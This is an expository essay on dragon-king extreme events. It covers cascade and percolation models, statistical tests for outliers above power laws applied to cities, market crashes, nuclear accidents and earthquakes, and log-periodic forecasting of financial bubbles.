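Later work supports the basic pattern but doesn't settle the theory. *Are Epileptic Seizures Quakes of the Brain?* (2011) found both a power law and a shoulder among the electrical pulses within a single rat seizure. *Microscale Neuronal Activity Collectively Drives Chaotic and Inflexible Dynamics at the Macroscale* describes recordings of individual neurons across whole brains. As the concentration of another convulsant increased, correlations between neurons fell off in a way that was less like a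 power law. The distance from a power law was 0.04 without the drug, 0.07 at the lower concentration and 0.44 at the higher one. But the data didn't make clear in which direction the brain had moved relative to the critical point. *Why Brain Criticality Is Clinically Relevant*, a review of the field, notes that researchers have identified shoulders like these by eye on logarithmic plots. It also describes conflicting evidence on whether seizures are themselves a critical phenomenon, and suggests that the studies may disagree because they measured different variables.

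### Damage that feeds on itself

A composite material under constant load develops tiny cracks, which emit bursts of sound. When a fibre cracks, the neighbouring fibres have to carry more of the load. While the cracks are few and scattered, the intact material around them can carry the extra load, and each crack stops growing. As damage accumulates, new cracks are more likely to meet old ones. The joined cracks shift more load onto the remaining material, until nothing nearby is strong enough to stop them.

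Li and colleagues compare this with percolation, the study of how connected clusters form. In a very large square grid whose links are switched on at random, every cluster is small compared with the grid when 49% of the links are on, but one cluster stretches from side to side at 51%, because the critical share for this grid is one half. The spanning cluster is the dragon-king, and the remaining clusters follow a power law with a cutoff. Real cracks join up in a similarly sudden way, but they are not random in the same way, because stress makes new cracks appear near old ones.

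The sizes of the sounds from the small cracks follow a power law, and the final rupture releases many times more energy than the largest of these cracks. Sornette presents size distributions from different stages of a sample's life and stresses how little they change. If that is right, a curve fitted shortly before the rupture would be nearly the same as one fitted at the start. Sornette and Ouillon, however, describe a power law whose upper cutoff increases as rupture approaches, in which case a series of fits would contain a warning. Engineers who predict the load at which a tank will burst use the acceleration of the sound energy, not the distribution of sizes. The material also affects whether anomalously large ruptures occur. In David Amitrano's computer model of rock, as summarised by Sornette and Ouillon, samples with low internal friction deform smoothly, and such ruptures appear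 only as higher friction makes the rock brittle.

*Self-Organization of Dragon Kings* (Lin, Burghardt and colleagues, 2017) compares two versions of a network model, one without runaway failures and one with them. In both, each node connects to three others and is either weak or strong. A weak node fails as soon as one neighbour fails. Strong nodes slowly decay into weak ones, and repairs occasionally turn a failed weak node into a strong one. In the first version, strong nodes never fail, so a failure can't spread beyond the cluster of weak nodes where it began. In the second, a strong node fails once two of its neighbours have failed, so a large failure can spread into the next cluster.

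With rare upgrades, the smaller failures followed a power law with an exponential cutoff in both versions. Only the version with vulnerable strong nodes also had failures that took down over 99.9% of the network. That version had the steeper power law, as in Gil and Sornette's model. An observer comparing the two records would notice the difference in slope, but with only one record and no large failure yet, they would have no reason to suspect that one could happen.

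If the first cluster to fail is larger than a critical size, the failure is more likely than not to run away and become system-wide. Lin and colleagues found that the critical size grows roughly as the number of nodes to the power 0.59, so it is only about 15 times larger in a network with 100 times as many nodes. The critical size is therefore a smaller share of a larger network.

Li and colleagues suspect that earthquakes divide similarly. In simulations of uniform faults, some ruptures stop on their own soon after they start, with an estimated maximum magnitude of 6 to 6.5. Others, the runaway ruptures, continue until they meet a strong barrier. The theory they favour is that the power law for earthquakes describes the ruptures that stop on their own, and that runaway ruptures need a separate distribution. The evidence from real earthquakes is much weaker than that from the laboratory.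 Sornette and Ouillon concluded in 2012 that nobody had irrefutable evidence of earthquakes above the power law.

### Why a good fit may show none of this

All these cases have the same statistical form. Two populations of events contribute to the tail, so the expected number of events per year larger than x is a sum:

λ(x) = λ₁ · (x / x_min)^(−μ) + λ₂ · S(x)

Here λ₁ is the yearly rate of ordinary events above the threshold x_min, λ₂ is the yearly rate of events from the second mechanism, and S(x) is the share of those events that exceed x.

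In the earlier record of 100 events in fifty years, the power law with μ = 1.5 gave events above 100 times the threshold a return period of 500 years, or a rate of 0.002 a year. Suppose that a second mechanism also has a 2% chance each year of causing an event, which is always above that size. The true rate is then about 0.022 a year, and the true return period is about 45 years. A fifty-year record has a 0.98^50, or 36%, chance of containing no event from the second mechanism. An analyst with such a record would see a hundred events on a straight line, find nothing wrong when testing the fit, and report a return period eleven times too long.

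A better estimate of μ wouldn't help, because μ and the yearly probability p of a strike enter the likelihood in separate factors. In a record without a strike, the analyst estimates μ from the sizes of the hundred events, and p appears only in the factor (1 − p)^50, the chance of fifty years without a strike. Even 10,000 smaller events from the same fifty years would therefore add nothing to what the analyst knows about p.

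The clean years do provide some evidence about how large p could be. If p were 5.8% a year, the chance of fifty clean years would be only 5%, so the upper bound on p at 95% confidence is about 6% a year. (This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean years.) That is not very reassuring, because at 5.8% a year the chance of at least one strike in the next decade is 45%. Lowering the bound to 1% a year would take about 300 clean years, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000.

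The calculation assumes that a strike would have stayed in the record. An inspector who examines only bridges that are still standing will find no collapses, however often bridges collapse, so the inspector's records can't be used to put a limit on the collapse rate. Rupture tests have the same problem, because a sample breaks only once and the record of any intact sample contains no rupture.

### Can a fit ever predict an event with a different cause?

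Sornette calls extrapolating new behaviour from past behaviour "fundamentally mistaken at phase transitions", because the new collective organisation is generally completely different from the old one. A more general claim would be that curve fitting cannot, even in principle, predict an event whose cause differs from that of the events in the fitted data. Whether that is true depends on how that cause relates to the data.

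Fitted trends can predict extreme events that have a different cause if the record already contains events from that cause. Sornette and Ouillon describe a rainfall study by Peters, Christensen and Neelin. The sizes of ordinary rain events follow a power law up to a point, then fall off roughly exponentially because the atmosphere can hold only so much water. Hurricanes, which draw energy from the warm sea and can last for weeks, extend the tail well beyond that point, but they produce no visible bump above the power law. Peters and colleagues used independent criteria to separate hurricanes from ordinary rain. Once events are labelled this way, an analyst can fit a curve to each population and add the two curves.

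The Venezuelan rainfall record may be a similar case. Süveges and Davison's more detailed model sorted the wet spells since 1961 into three types. Two were concentrated on a single day and had a maximum possible size, and the third consisted of longer rainy periods with a heavy tail. The 1999 storm was of the third type, so milder wet spells of that type may have been in the record for decades. But the model's data included the 1999 storm, so the model doesn't show that an analyst would have found the three types beforehand.

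When the record includes events caused by the second mechanism, extrapolation works in principle, but there may be too little data to estimate their rate precisely. One strike in fifty years gives a 95% interval for the yearly probability from 0.05% to about 11%. Ten strikes in 500 years narrow this to between about 1% and 3.7%.

In other cases the second mechanism could have struck at any time in the record but happened not to. A fit to the ordinary events then gives the wrong answer, but the record is still informative, because a high strike rate would have made a record without strikes unlikely. How far the strike-free years should change a forecast depends on what the forecaster believed beforehand. Suppose one forecaster expected a strike rate of 2% a year and gave this estimate the same weight as fifty years of observation. Fifty years without a strike should halve the estimate to 1%.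 If another forecaster expected 0.1% a year and gave this the weight of a thousand years, the same record should lower the estimate only to 0.095%. The two estimates would still differ by about a factor of ten, and reanalyzing the hundred ordinary events would not bring them closer.

Data from comparable systems can do more to settle such a disagreement. A manufacturer can't tell from the small cracks in an intact pressure tank how often tanks of its type burst, but it can load 200 similar tanks until they break and fit a curve to the results. So it is too strong to say that fitted trends can never predict extreme events with a different cause if the forecaster may also fit data from other systems.

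The general claim is strongest when the conditions for the second mechanism have not yet arisen. This is probably common, because the amplifying mechanism need not always be present, as Marković and Gros (2013) also note in *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature*. If a rat has received only low doses of the convulsant, a researcher could record 10,000 of its seizures and estimate μ to within about 1%. The researcher still could not tell from those seizures whether somebody will give the rat a high dose tomorrow.

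Bayes' theorem makes this exact. Let D be the record so far and F the future event that the new conditions would cause:

P(F given D) / P(not F given D) = [P(D given F) / P(D given not F)] × [P(F) / P(not F)]

The odds after seeing the record are the odds before, multiplied by the ratio in the square brackets, which compares how probable the record is under each of the two possibilities. If the future dose has no connection with past seizures, the record is equally probable under both, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, no matter how long the record is or how well the curve fits it.

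The forecast has to come from elsewhere:

P(large event) = P(conditions arise) × P(event if they do) + P(conditions don't arise) × P(event from the fit)

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that a rat will be given a high dose next year, and a 50% chance of a very large seizure if it is. If it isn't, the fit to low-dose seizures puts the chance at 0.2%. The total chance is then 5.2%, of which the fit supplies less than 0.2 percentage points. Doubling the fitted probability would raise the total only to 5.4%, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the 10% and the 50%. The forecaster could estimate the 50% from experiments on other rats, and the 10% from knowing what the researcher plans to do.

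The argument holds only if the record contains no trace of the approaching change. If coupling has been strengthening for years, the cutoff of the power law may have moved, or the intervals between events may have become more regular. Such a record is more probable if a change is coming than if it isn't, so it should raise the odds of one. Sornette himself warns against extrapolation at phase transitions, but adds that it is also a mistake to treat the new regime as unrelated to the old one. However, fitting a single curve to all the sizes discards the order in which the events occurred, and with it much of this evidence.

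A record of ordinary events looks the same whether the second mechanism was always possible or has only just become possible, so a forecaster needs to find out when its conditions arose. Suppose that a power grid has run for fifty years without a total blackout, but that one became possible only five years ago, when the operators connected the grid to its neighbours. The first forty-five years are then irrelevant. The last five bound the probability of a total blackout below 45% a year, whereas fifty relevant years would have bounded it below 6%.

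## Testing whether the largest events belong with the rest

If the record contains a few events that look too large, an analyst can test whether a single power law could plausibly have produced them together with the smaller events. The null hypothesis is that all the events come from the same power law. The test gives a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. A small p-value is evidence against a single power law, but it isn't the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and it doesn't identify a different mechanism.

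### The DK-test

Pisarenko and Sornette (2011), in *Robust Statistical Tests of Dragon-Kings beyond Power Law Distributions*, designed the DK-test to detect even one dragon-king among a few tens of events. It has four steps:

1. Divide each size by the threshold and take the natural logarithm.
2. Rank the events from largest to smallest and measure the gap between each logarithm and the next one down. For the smallest event, use the logarithm itself.
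3. Multiply each gap by the event's rank.
4. Divide the mean of the top r weighted gaps by the mean of the others, where r is the number of suspected dragon-kings.

In symbols, with x_1 the largest event and x_n the smallest:

T = mean(z_1, …, z_r) / mean(z_(r+1), …, z_n), where z_k = k · (ln x_k − ln x_(k+1))

The test weights the gaps because those near the top are naturally wider. In a power law, the gap below rank k averages 1/(kμ), so multiplying by k gives every gap the same average, 1/μ. The exponent μ then cancels in the ratio, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate it. Under the null hypothesis, T follows an F distribution with 2r and 2(n − r) degrees of freedom. The p-value is the probability that a draw from this distribution exceeds the observed T.

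The table shows the test applied to the five events used earlier to estimate an exponent. Their sizes are 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3 and 10 times the threshold.

| Rank | Size | Gap between logarithms | Gap times rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.18 | 0.91 |

With r = 1, T is 1.20 divided by the mean of the other four, 0.87, which gives 1.38. For a single suspect, the p-value is (1 + T/(n − 1))^−(n − 1), which here is 0.30. The largest event is more than three times the size of the second largest, but this is unremarkable for a power law.

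With 20 events and a ratio of 4, the same formula gives (1 + 4/19)^−19, or about 0.027. If μ is close to 1, a ratio of 4 means the largest event is about 55 times the size of the second. For the result to fall below 0.10, the cutoff that Pisarenko and Sornette use, the largest event would still have to be about 12 times the size of the second. In large samples the formula approaches the rule given earlier for Paris, that the largest value is at least c times the second largest with probability c^(−μ).

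Programming the test from the steps above is safer, because two published formulas contain slips. Pisarenko and Sornette subtract the wrong neighbour when they define the gaps. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (Wheatley and Sornette, 2015) prints sums where the ratio needs means. Using sums would change the p-value from 0.027 to 0.81 in the example with 20 events.

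### London, Moscow and the German cities

Pisarenko and Sornette's other test, the U-test, does require an estimate of μ. The analyst fits the power law so that the sizes of the suspected outliers don't influence it, then calculates the probability that the event at each rank would be at least as large as the one observed. For the largest of n events, p = 1 − (1 − q)^n, where q is the fitted probability that any one event is at least that large.

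London had 7.6 million inhabitants in the data, about 150 times the threshold of 50,300. The other British cities gave a μ of 1.50, which implies that about one city in 1,900 should be as large as London. The chance of at least one among 194 cities is 9.8%, just below the 10% cutoff. The DK-test also gave a p-value below 0.10, provided that it compared London's gap with at least five others. For Russia, the DK-test identified Moscow and St Petersburg as dragon-kings, but the U-test gave p-values of at least 0.21 for all of the ten largest cities.

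The range of cities used for comparison can change the result completely, as it did for Germany and for urban areas in the United States.

| Data | Ranks used to fit the power law | μ | Dragon-kings found |
|---|---|---|---|
| German cities | 2 to 55 | 1.32 | None |
| German cities | 5 to 15 | 4.54 | Four |
| US urban areas | 2 to 39 | 1.29 | None |
| US urban areas | 4 to 14 | 2.82 | New York, Los Angeles and Chicago, marginally |

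Pisarenko and Sornette therefore suggest defining a dragon-king relative to a stated number of the next largest observations. This makes the claim precise, but an analyst can often create or remove a dragon-king by changing that number.

The result also depends on how a city's boundaries are drawn. Paris is a dragon-king among continuously built-up areas (p = 0.007 on the DK-test) but not among administrative cities. The reverse is true of London.

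Pisarenko and Sornette applied the DK-test to the cities of 13 countries, and two countries, Britain and Russia, failed at a 10% cutoff. If every country followed a power law, an average of 1.3 would fail by chance, and the probability of at least two failing would be 38%. The evidence for London is stronger than this result alone, because Wheatley and Sornette found it to be a clear outlier with a different statistic and at every sample size they tried. For the Paris built-up area, their p-values ranged from 0.02 to 0.15.

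### Intervals around the fitted curve

Janczura and Weron's test works for any fitted distribution, not just a power law. If the fit is right, the number of events above a given size follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a fixed number of tosses of a biased coin. The analyst can draw an interval around the fitted curve at each size and look for events outside it. In the earlier example of 100 events with μ = 1.5, the power law predicts an average of 0.1 events above 100 times the threshold. One such event would fall inside a 95% interval, but two would not, since the chance of two or more is only 0.5%.

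Weron and Janczura (2012), in slides on the test, caution that each interval is valid only at a single event size. A band that contains the whole curve with 95% confidence has to be wider, so an analyst who searches the entire tail for events outside the narrower intervals will raise false alarms more than 5% of the time.

### How the tests go wrong

Several dragon-kings can prevent a test from detecting one another, which statisticians call masking. If the two largest events are enormous but almost equal, the gap between them is tiny, so a DK-test with r = 1 detects neither. Setting r too high causes the opposite error, swamping, where true outliers make the test reject and the analyst labels ordinary events as outliers too.

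Sequential tests are designed to avoid both errors by determining the number of outliers as they go. An inward test starts with the largest event, removes it if it is an outlier, and moves to the next largest until it reaches one that is not. An outward test sets aside the largest events, for example the top nine, then starts with the tenth and works upward. When it finds an outlier, it counts all larger events as outliers too. Wheatley and Sornette made the inward test more resistant to masking by comparing each suspected outlier only with events that are not suspected outliers. They also tried a mixture model, which adds a bell-shaped cluster of large events to the ordinary distribution and tests whether the fit improves.

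They ran each method on 5,000 simulated samples of 50 events, with a nominal false alarm rate of 10%. The table shows how often each method reported outliers.

| What the sample contained | Inward test | Outward test | Mixture model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 10% | 11% | 14% |
| One outlier | 64% | 30% | 9% |
| Five outliers of similar size | 4% | 91% | 95% |
| Five outliers of varied size | 95% | 96% | 63% |

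The best method depends on how many outliers there are and how they are spread, which an analyst usually learns by looking at the data. But choosing a test, or a value of r, after looking makes false alarms more common. The correction needed for the outward test indicates how large this effect is. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 10%, Wheatley and Sornette had to run each step at the 2.8% level with 30 events and up to five suspects, and at the 1.8% level with 50 events and up to ten suspects. Someone who tries five values of r and reports the smallest p-value needs a similar correction.

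Wheatley and Sornette's own analysis of Black Monday, the stock market crash of 19 October 1987, shows how hard it is to avoid this. An earlier study tested the two largest daily losses on the Dow Jones index between 1977 and 2005, after adjusting for changing volatility, and found no outliers. They object that the second largest loss masked the largest, and that the study included too many small losses, which made the fitted tail too heavy. They tested the six largest losses together and got p-values below 0.04 for every sample size from 20 to 200. However, they chose six because the plot of losses bends there. The six include the first day of trading after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a day in 1991 whose loss they cannot explain, so even a real bend would not point to a common mechanism.

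A wrong null distribution can distort the results more than a poor choice of r. In another simulation, Wheatley and Sornette drew 30 events from a distribution with no outliers but a somewhat fatter tail than the null hypothesis assumed. The tests reported outliers in 30–50% of samples instead of 10%. Checking the fit beforehand gave little protection, because even a likelihood ratio test against the true distribution failed to reject the wrong one about half the time. Wheatley and Sornette recommend repeating the outlier test at successively higher thresholds and accepting the result only if it persists. For samples of n = 10 to 100 events, their rough rule is to require n/10 rejections in a row.

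A null distribution fitted to data from another period can also be the wrong one. Wheatley and Sornette fitted a power law with μ = 1.05 to epidemics since 1960 and tested earlier epidemics against it. They report a p-value of 0.002 for a cholera outbreak in Egypt in 1947, which killed 10,276 people. That p-value is hard to reconcile with their data, in which 20 epidemics since 1960 killed more than about 4,300 people each. The outbreak was therefore at most 2.4 times as deadly as the next largest event in the sample, and a power law with that exponent produces a gap that wide about 40% of the time. The influenza pandemic of 1918, with an estimated 50 million deaths, does lie far above the fitted line. But sanitation, vaccines and antibiotics have changed conditions since then, so the test mainly shows that a fit to modern epidemics would have predicted 1918 poorly.

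With few data, the tests also miss real outliers. The single outlier in the table was roughly 15 times as large as the typical maximum of the other 49 events (taking μ as 1), yet the inward test missed it in more than a third of samples. If one record in ten contained an outlier like this, then in 1,000 records the inward test would correctly detect 64 and raise 90 false alarms, so only about 42% of its positive results would be right. Weron and Janczura's slides give an event outside a 95% interval a 95% probability of being a dragon-king, which is wrong because that probability also depends on how common dragon-kings are.

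### The dispute over Nasdaq crashes

According to Sornette and Ouillon, Janczura and Weron applied their test in two ways to drawdowns of the Nasdaq index between February 1971 and May 2000. When they fitted a curve to all the drawdowns, most of the largest 10% were outliers, in line with Johansen and Sornette's earlier finding. When they fitted only the drawdowns between the top 10% and the top 1%, which is the version they prefer, none of the largest were outliers.

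Sornette and Ouillon reply that the two results are compatible. They interpret the smallest 90% of drawdowns as following one distribution and the largest 10% as following another, whose fatter tail reflects other mechanisms. If the largest 10% are all of one kind, a test confined to them should not find outliers.

The fit to all drawdowns shows that the chosen curve fails in the tail. But a single mechanism whose distribution has a different shape would produce the same result, so this is not yet evidence of two mechanisms. The reply also changes the original claim, which was about a handful of crashes, because a mechanism behind one drawdown in ten is hardly exceptional.

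The fit to the tail shows that the greatest crashes are about as large as one would expect from the other large drawdowns. It can't show that they share a cause with small drawdowns, because it excludes the small ones. This version of the test can detect outliers, since it found them in Australian electricity prices. The result is good news for forecasters whether or not large and small drawdowns share a cause. If a second mechanism produces the largest 10% of drawdowns, the record already contains many of its events, and forecasters can extrapolate a curve fitted to those events to the size of a great crash.

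Wheatley and Sornette later looked at price falls within single trading days, using futures on 11 stock indices from 2005 to 2011, and found outliers in eight of them. The largest outlier in each of the five European markets coincided with the London bombings of 7 July 2005. In the three American markets, the largest was the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trades set off further trades. Sornette defines a dragon-king as the product of amplification inside the system. The flash crash fits that definition, but a market's reaction to a bombing may not, and the test does not distinguish between them.

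### Nuclear accidents

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, compiled 174 accidents at nuclear facilities from 1946 to 2014. They had radiation scores for 33 of these, on a logarithmic scale where each extra point means ten times as much radiation released. Four accidents scored between 7 and 8: Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and Kyshtym, a Soviet accident of 1957. None of the other 29 scored above 5. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that beyond a certain point, failures cascade and operators lose control.

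The gap is striking, but only 15 accidents scored above 3.5, where the fitted distribution begins. The mixture model gave a p-value of 0.04. Wheatley and Sornette's reanalysis in the same year, which also applied the other tests, gave 0.01 with the same fitted values.

| Test of the four largest releases | Top 15 accidents | Top 20 accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture model, p-value | 0.01 | 0.06 |
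| DK-test, p-value | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Inward test, p-value | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Outward test, outliers found | Four | None |

Wheatley and Sornette rely on the mixture model because the four points form a cluster, and the mixture model performs best on clusters, while the inward test fails on them. That is a good reason, but they could know this only after seeing the cluster. In their simulations with 15 events, the mixture model also raised false alarms 16% of the time instead of 10%. The fit is also uncertain. Extrapolating from the smaller releases gives 1.2 accidents above a score of 7, but a slope one standard error shallower gives 3.4, close to the four that occurred.

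The evidence is weaker for financial damage. For the three costliest accidents since 1980, the DK-test gave p-values of about 0.09 to 0.11. Three Mile Island is not among them, because it did about a sixtieth of Fukushima's damage despite releasing more radiation on this scale. Wheatley and colleagues concluded that there were too few data to describe a separate regime for damage, and used a power law whose exponent drops from 0.55 to 0.4 above $1.1 billion. The lower value comes from five accidents and has a standard error of 0.19, so the two exponents may not differ. Yet the change roughly doubles the probability that an accident costs as much as Fukushima, about $170 billion. Their model gives a 50% chance of a loss at least that large within 50 years, which they call tremendously uncertain.

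Pooling accidents from different decades may also be a mistake. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) reports the same power-law tail in five successive periods between 1957 and 2011, but Wheatley and colleagues had more data and found a change around 1980. Among accidents costing at least $20 million, the median cost fell from $283 million to $77 million, while the tail became heavier. The difference between the two periods has a p-value of 0.015, although they picked the date after seeing the data. If the change is real, the radiation test combines two regimes, since two of its four dragon-kings happened before 1980.

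### Great earthquakes

Nobody has clearly confirmed a great earthquake as a dragon-king. Li and colleagues, who favour the idea, wrote in a 2024 review that seismologists had not yet carried out any tests aimed at the question. A 2025 paper on the Haicheng and Tangshan earthquakes still calls them "potential" dragon-kings.

Part of the difficulty is deciding which earthquakes to include in the sample. Li and colleagues plotted the magnitude 8.0 Wenchuan earthquake of 2008 with others within distances of 100 to 2,000 kilometres and over periods of 10 to 30 years. It looked like an outlier in every combination except the largest area with the longest period. But they centred every area on Wenchuan, so even the smallest was certain to include a great earthquake, however rarely one strikes an area of that size. The apparent outliers are therefore weak evidence that Wenchuan doesn't belong with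 the rest.

Aftershocks create another problem, because the tests assume independent events. The largest aftershock is typically about 1.2 magnitude units below the main shock. Earthquakes generally become about ten times rarer with each extra unit of magnitude, so if they were independent, the largest would exceed the second largest by at least that much about 6% of the time (10^−1.2). A DK-test at the 10% cutoff would therefore label the main shock of a typical sequence a dragon-king. But Li and colleagues cite work that explains this gap with an ordinary power law and the tendency of larger earthquakes to trigger more aftershocks.

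Sachs and colleagues found that the 2004 Parkfield earthquake in California, at magnitude 5.95, exceeded the 5.65 they extrapolated from smaller earthquakes nearby. Several critics whose work the review summarises consider this difference too small to be convincing. If the fitted line implies an average of one earthquake of at least 5.65, it implies an average of about 0.5 earthquakes of at least 5.95, which gives a roughly 40% chance of at least one. Main and Naylor add that the search for dragon-kings may itself bias the results, because researchers test gaps after noticing that they are large.

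The best statistical evidence that the largest events differ from the rest comes from a study of 14 subduction zones, where earthquakes above about magnitude 8.1 seem to follow their own distribution. But Li and colleagues also list this study among those where the largest earthquakes are rarer than the power law implies, whereas dragon-king theory predicts that they are more common. One physical explanation is that once a rupture has broken through the full thickness of the brittle crust, it can only grow lengthwise.

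A theory about mechanisms can also mislead a forecaster more than a simple extrapolation would. Before the Tohoku earthquake of 2011, hazard analysts divided the fault off Japan into segments, and their calculations made a magnitude 9 there seem essentially impossible. The earthquake reached magnitude 9.0 and involved at least three segments. Worldwide, about one earthquake a year reaches magnitude 8 or more, and extrapolating from that rate gives roughly one per decade of magnitude 9 or more. This would have been a reason not to rule one out off Japan, although it doesn't predict where one will strike.

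## Forecasting from warning signs instead of the tail

A power law fitted to past crashes or earthquakes gives next month the same probability of disaster as any other month. If extreme events build up before they happen, a forecaster could do better by monitoring the current state of the system. Researchers have mostly looked for two signs of an approaching transition: growth that keeps accelerating and increasingly slow recovery from small disturbances.

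### A formula for growth that can't last

Sornette's main tool for detecting accelerating growth is the log-periodic power law singularity model, or LPPLS, which he developed with Anders Johansen and Olivier Ledoit to describe financial bubbles. (Older papers call it LPPL.) Filimonov and Sornette (2011), in *A Stable and Robust Calibration Scheme of the Log-Periodic Power Law Model*, write the expected logarithm of the price p at time t as:

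ln p = A + B(t_c − t)^m + C(t_c − t)^m cos(ω ln(t_c − t) − φ)

The formula has seven parameters:

- t_c is the critical time, when the bubble is most likely to end
- A is the logarithm of the price at t_c
- B sets how far the logarithm of the price is below A before then
- m sets the shape of the acceleration
- C sets the size of the oscillations around the accelerating curve
- ω sets how quickly the oscillations speed up
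- φ shifts the oscillations in time.

Without the oscillations, the growth rate is −Bm(t_c − t)^(m−1). In a bubble, B is negative and m is between 0 and 1. As t approaches t_c, (t_c − t)^m shrinks to zero, so the price reaches a finite level. But the growth rate becomes infinite because its exponent, m − 1, is negative. The table shows this for m = 0.5 and B = −0.2, with time in months.

| Months before t_c | Price, as a share of its value at t_c | Growth rate per month |
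|---|---|---|
| 36 | 30% | 1.7% |
| 9 | 55% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 82% | 10% |
| 0.01 (about seven hours) | 98% | 100% |
| 0 | 100% | infinite |

With m = 1 and no oscillations, the growth rate is constant and the formula describes plain exponential growth. The price itself becomes infinite only if m is negative and B is positive. The formula has no meaning after t_c. According to *Financial bubbles* (2014), a bubble may end in a crash, while a "negative bubble" of accelerating losses may end in a rally.

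The cosine term produces oscillations that get faster as t_c approaches. Each full oscillation divides the remaining time by e^(2π/ω). If ω is about 9, this factor is about 2, so peaks might come 16, 8, 4 and 2 months before t_c.

The economic argument for the formula is that investors need compensation for the risk of a crash. If a crash would cut the price by 20% and has a 5% chance of happening this month, the price has to rise by about 1% in a month without a crash to compensate them. As traders imitate one another more, the risk grows and the price has to rise faster. Filimonov and Sornette derive the formula by assuming that the risk per unit of time grows as (t_c − t)^(m−1), with oscillations. The total risk up to t_c is finite when m is positive, so a bubble can reach t_c without crashing. Sornette therefore claims only to predict when a bubble will end, which may happen through a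 plateau or a slow decline instead of a crash.

This argument does not explain large bubbles well. If a price triples and a crash would take 30% of it, the model implies an accumulated risk of ln 3 / 0.3, or about 3.7. The chance of surviving that much risk is e^(−3.7), about 2.5%, so under the model most bubbles would crash long before the price tripled. *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model* (2010) raises another objection. The argument requires the expected price to rise throughout the bubble, but early fits did not always meet this condition. The formula may still describe prices well even if this explanation for it is wrong.

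### Why the predicted dates are unstable

An analyst calibrates the model by finding the seven parameters that minimize the squared differences between the formula and the logarithm of the observed price. For any given t_c, m, ω and φ, the best A, B and C follow from linear equations. Searching over the first four is hard because many combinations fit better than all their neighbours without being the best overall. Filimonov and Sornette made the search easier by replacing the shifted cosine with a cosine and a sine that have separate amplitudes, which removes φ and leaves only t_c, m and ω to search over. For any fixed t_c, they never found more than three clearly distinct solutions in six-month windows of the Shanghai stock index from 1999 to 2011.

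They also warn that a fit always produces some result, whether or not there is a bubble. They keep only fits with parameter values typical of past bubbles, such as m between 0.1 and 0.9 and ω between 6 and 13. Researchers still use their scheme. For example, *Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets* (2025) applies it to the Iranian stock market.

Even when analysts can reliably find the best fit, its date can be unreliable, because fits with very different dates can be almost equally good. Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010), in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, measured how quickly the fit worsens as the parameters change. For the Hong Kong crash of 1987, some combinations of parameters affected the fit about a billion times more than others. In the fit to log prices, the combination with the least effect consisted almost entirely of t_c, the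 predicted date. A small change in the data can therefore move that date a long way, and adding or removing a single data point sometimes changes whether the analyst diagnoses a bubble.

Brée and colleagues then created 1,000 artificial price series from the formula, with noise like that in the Hong Kong data. The average estimate of t_c was accurate from about 60 trading days before the crash. But a forecaster has only one series, and the standard deviation of a single estimate was about half the remaining time. With 60 trading days left, the 95% interval runs from tomorrow to about 120 trading days from now. Brée and colleagues also give an 80% interval of plus or minus a third of the remaining time, but with that standard deviation it would contain the true date only about 50% of the time. Real prices should give worse results, since they need not follow the formula.

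Sornette and Johansen concede in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, their reply to criticism by James Feigenbaum, that noise and distance from t_c strongly affect power-law estimates. They argue that the oscillations help because the fit can "lock in" on them, but Brée and colleagues found only a slight loss of precision when they left the oscillations out. Feigenbaum had found that the oscillations were no longer statistically significant when he excluded the last year of data. Sornette and Johansen answer that they would not have made a prediction so early, and that their own predictions used data ending at most a few months before t_c. The model's developers therefore treat it as a short-range tool.

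### Forecasts made before the event

The best-known success is the forecast of the 2008 oil price peak. *The 2006-2008 Oil Bubble and Beyond* (Sornette, Woodard and Zhou, 2008) used data up to 27 May to diagnose a bubble that was close to a local peak or had already reached it. The paper added that this might be only a temporary peak within a larger bubble. *Financial Bubbles, Real Estate bubbles, Derivative Bubbles* (2009) reports that the price peaked at $145.29 on 3 July and had fallen 72% to $40.81 by 5 December. A later account, *Diagnosis and Prediction of Tipping Points in Financial Markets* (2010), gives the 80% interval for the end of the bubble as 17 May to 14 July, which includes the peak. But the interval began ten days before the last data point, and the forecast gave no indication of how far the price would fall.

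Other forecasts were close but not exact. In October 2007, Sornette presented a forecast that a bubble in Chinese shares listed in Hong Kong would end in early 2008. The index fell by 20% about a month later, and by more than 65% over the following six months. He counts this as a success, although the fall began before the predicted date. In July 2009, his group gave 17 to 27 July as the most likely time for a crash in Shanghai. The index peaked on 4 August and then lost more than a fifth of its value that month.

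Individual successes like these can't establish a success rate, because forecasters may publicize only their hits. *Testing for financial crashes* cites an early critique by Laloux and colleagues, who knew of two crash predictions published in advance, one correct and one wrong. Sornette's group designed a better test, described in *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2009). They kept their forecast documents private and published only a digital fingerprint of each, a string of characters that would change if anyone altered the document. Six months later they released all the documents, including those with failed forecasts.

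To make a forecast, they fitted the formula to many overlapping stretches of a price series, kept the fits with acceptable parameters, and reported a range of values for t_c. The bubble should end within the 20–80% window 60% of the time. The table gives the results of the first round.

| Asset | 20–80% window | What happened | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian shares | 27 October to 29 November 2009 | Rapid growth gave way to a plateau, and an 11% fall came about two weeks after even the wider 5–95% window | Success |
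| European corporate bonds | 27 October 2009 to 16 January 2010 | Growth had already slowed one to two months before the forecast, and the largest fall was 0.7% | Bubble already over |
| Gold | 5 November 2009 to 25 February 2010 | A 13% fall over 68 days began inside the window | Success |
| Cotton | 31 December 2009 to 16 March 2010 | A 12% fall inside the window, then a strong rebound | Partial success or failure |

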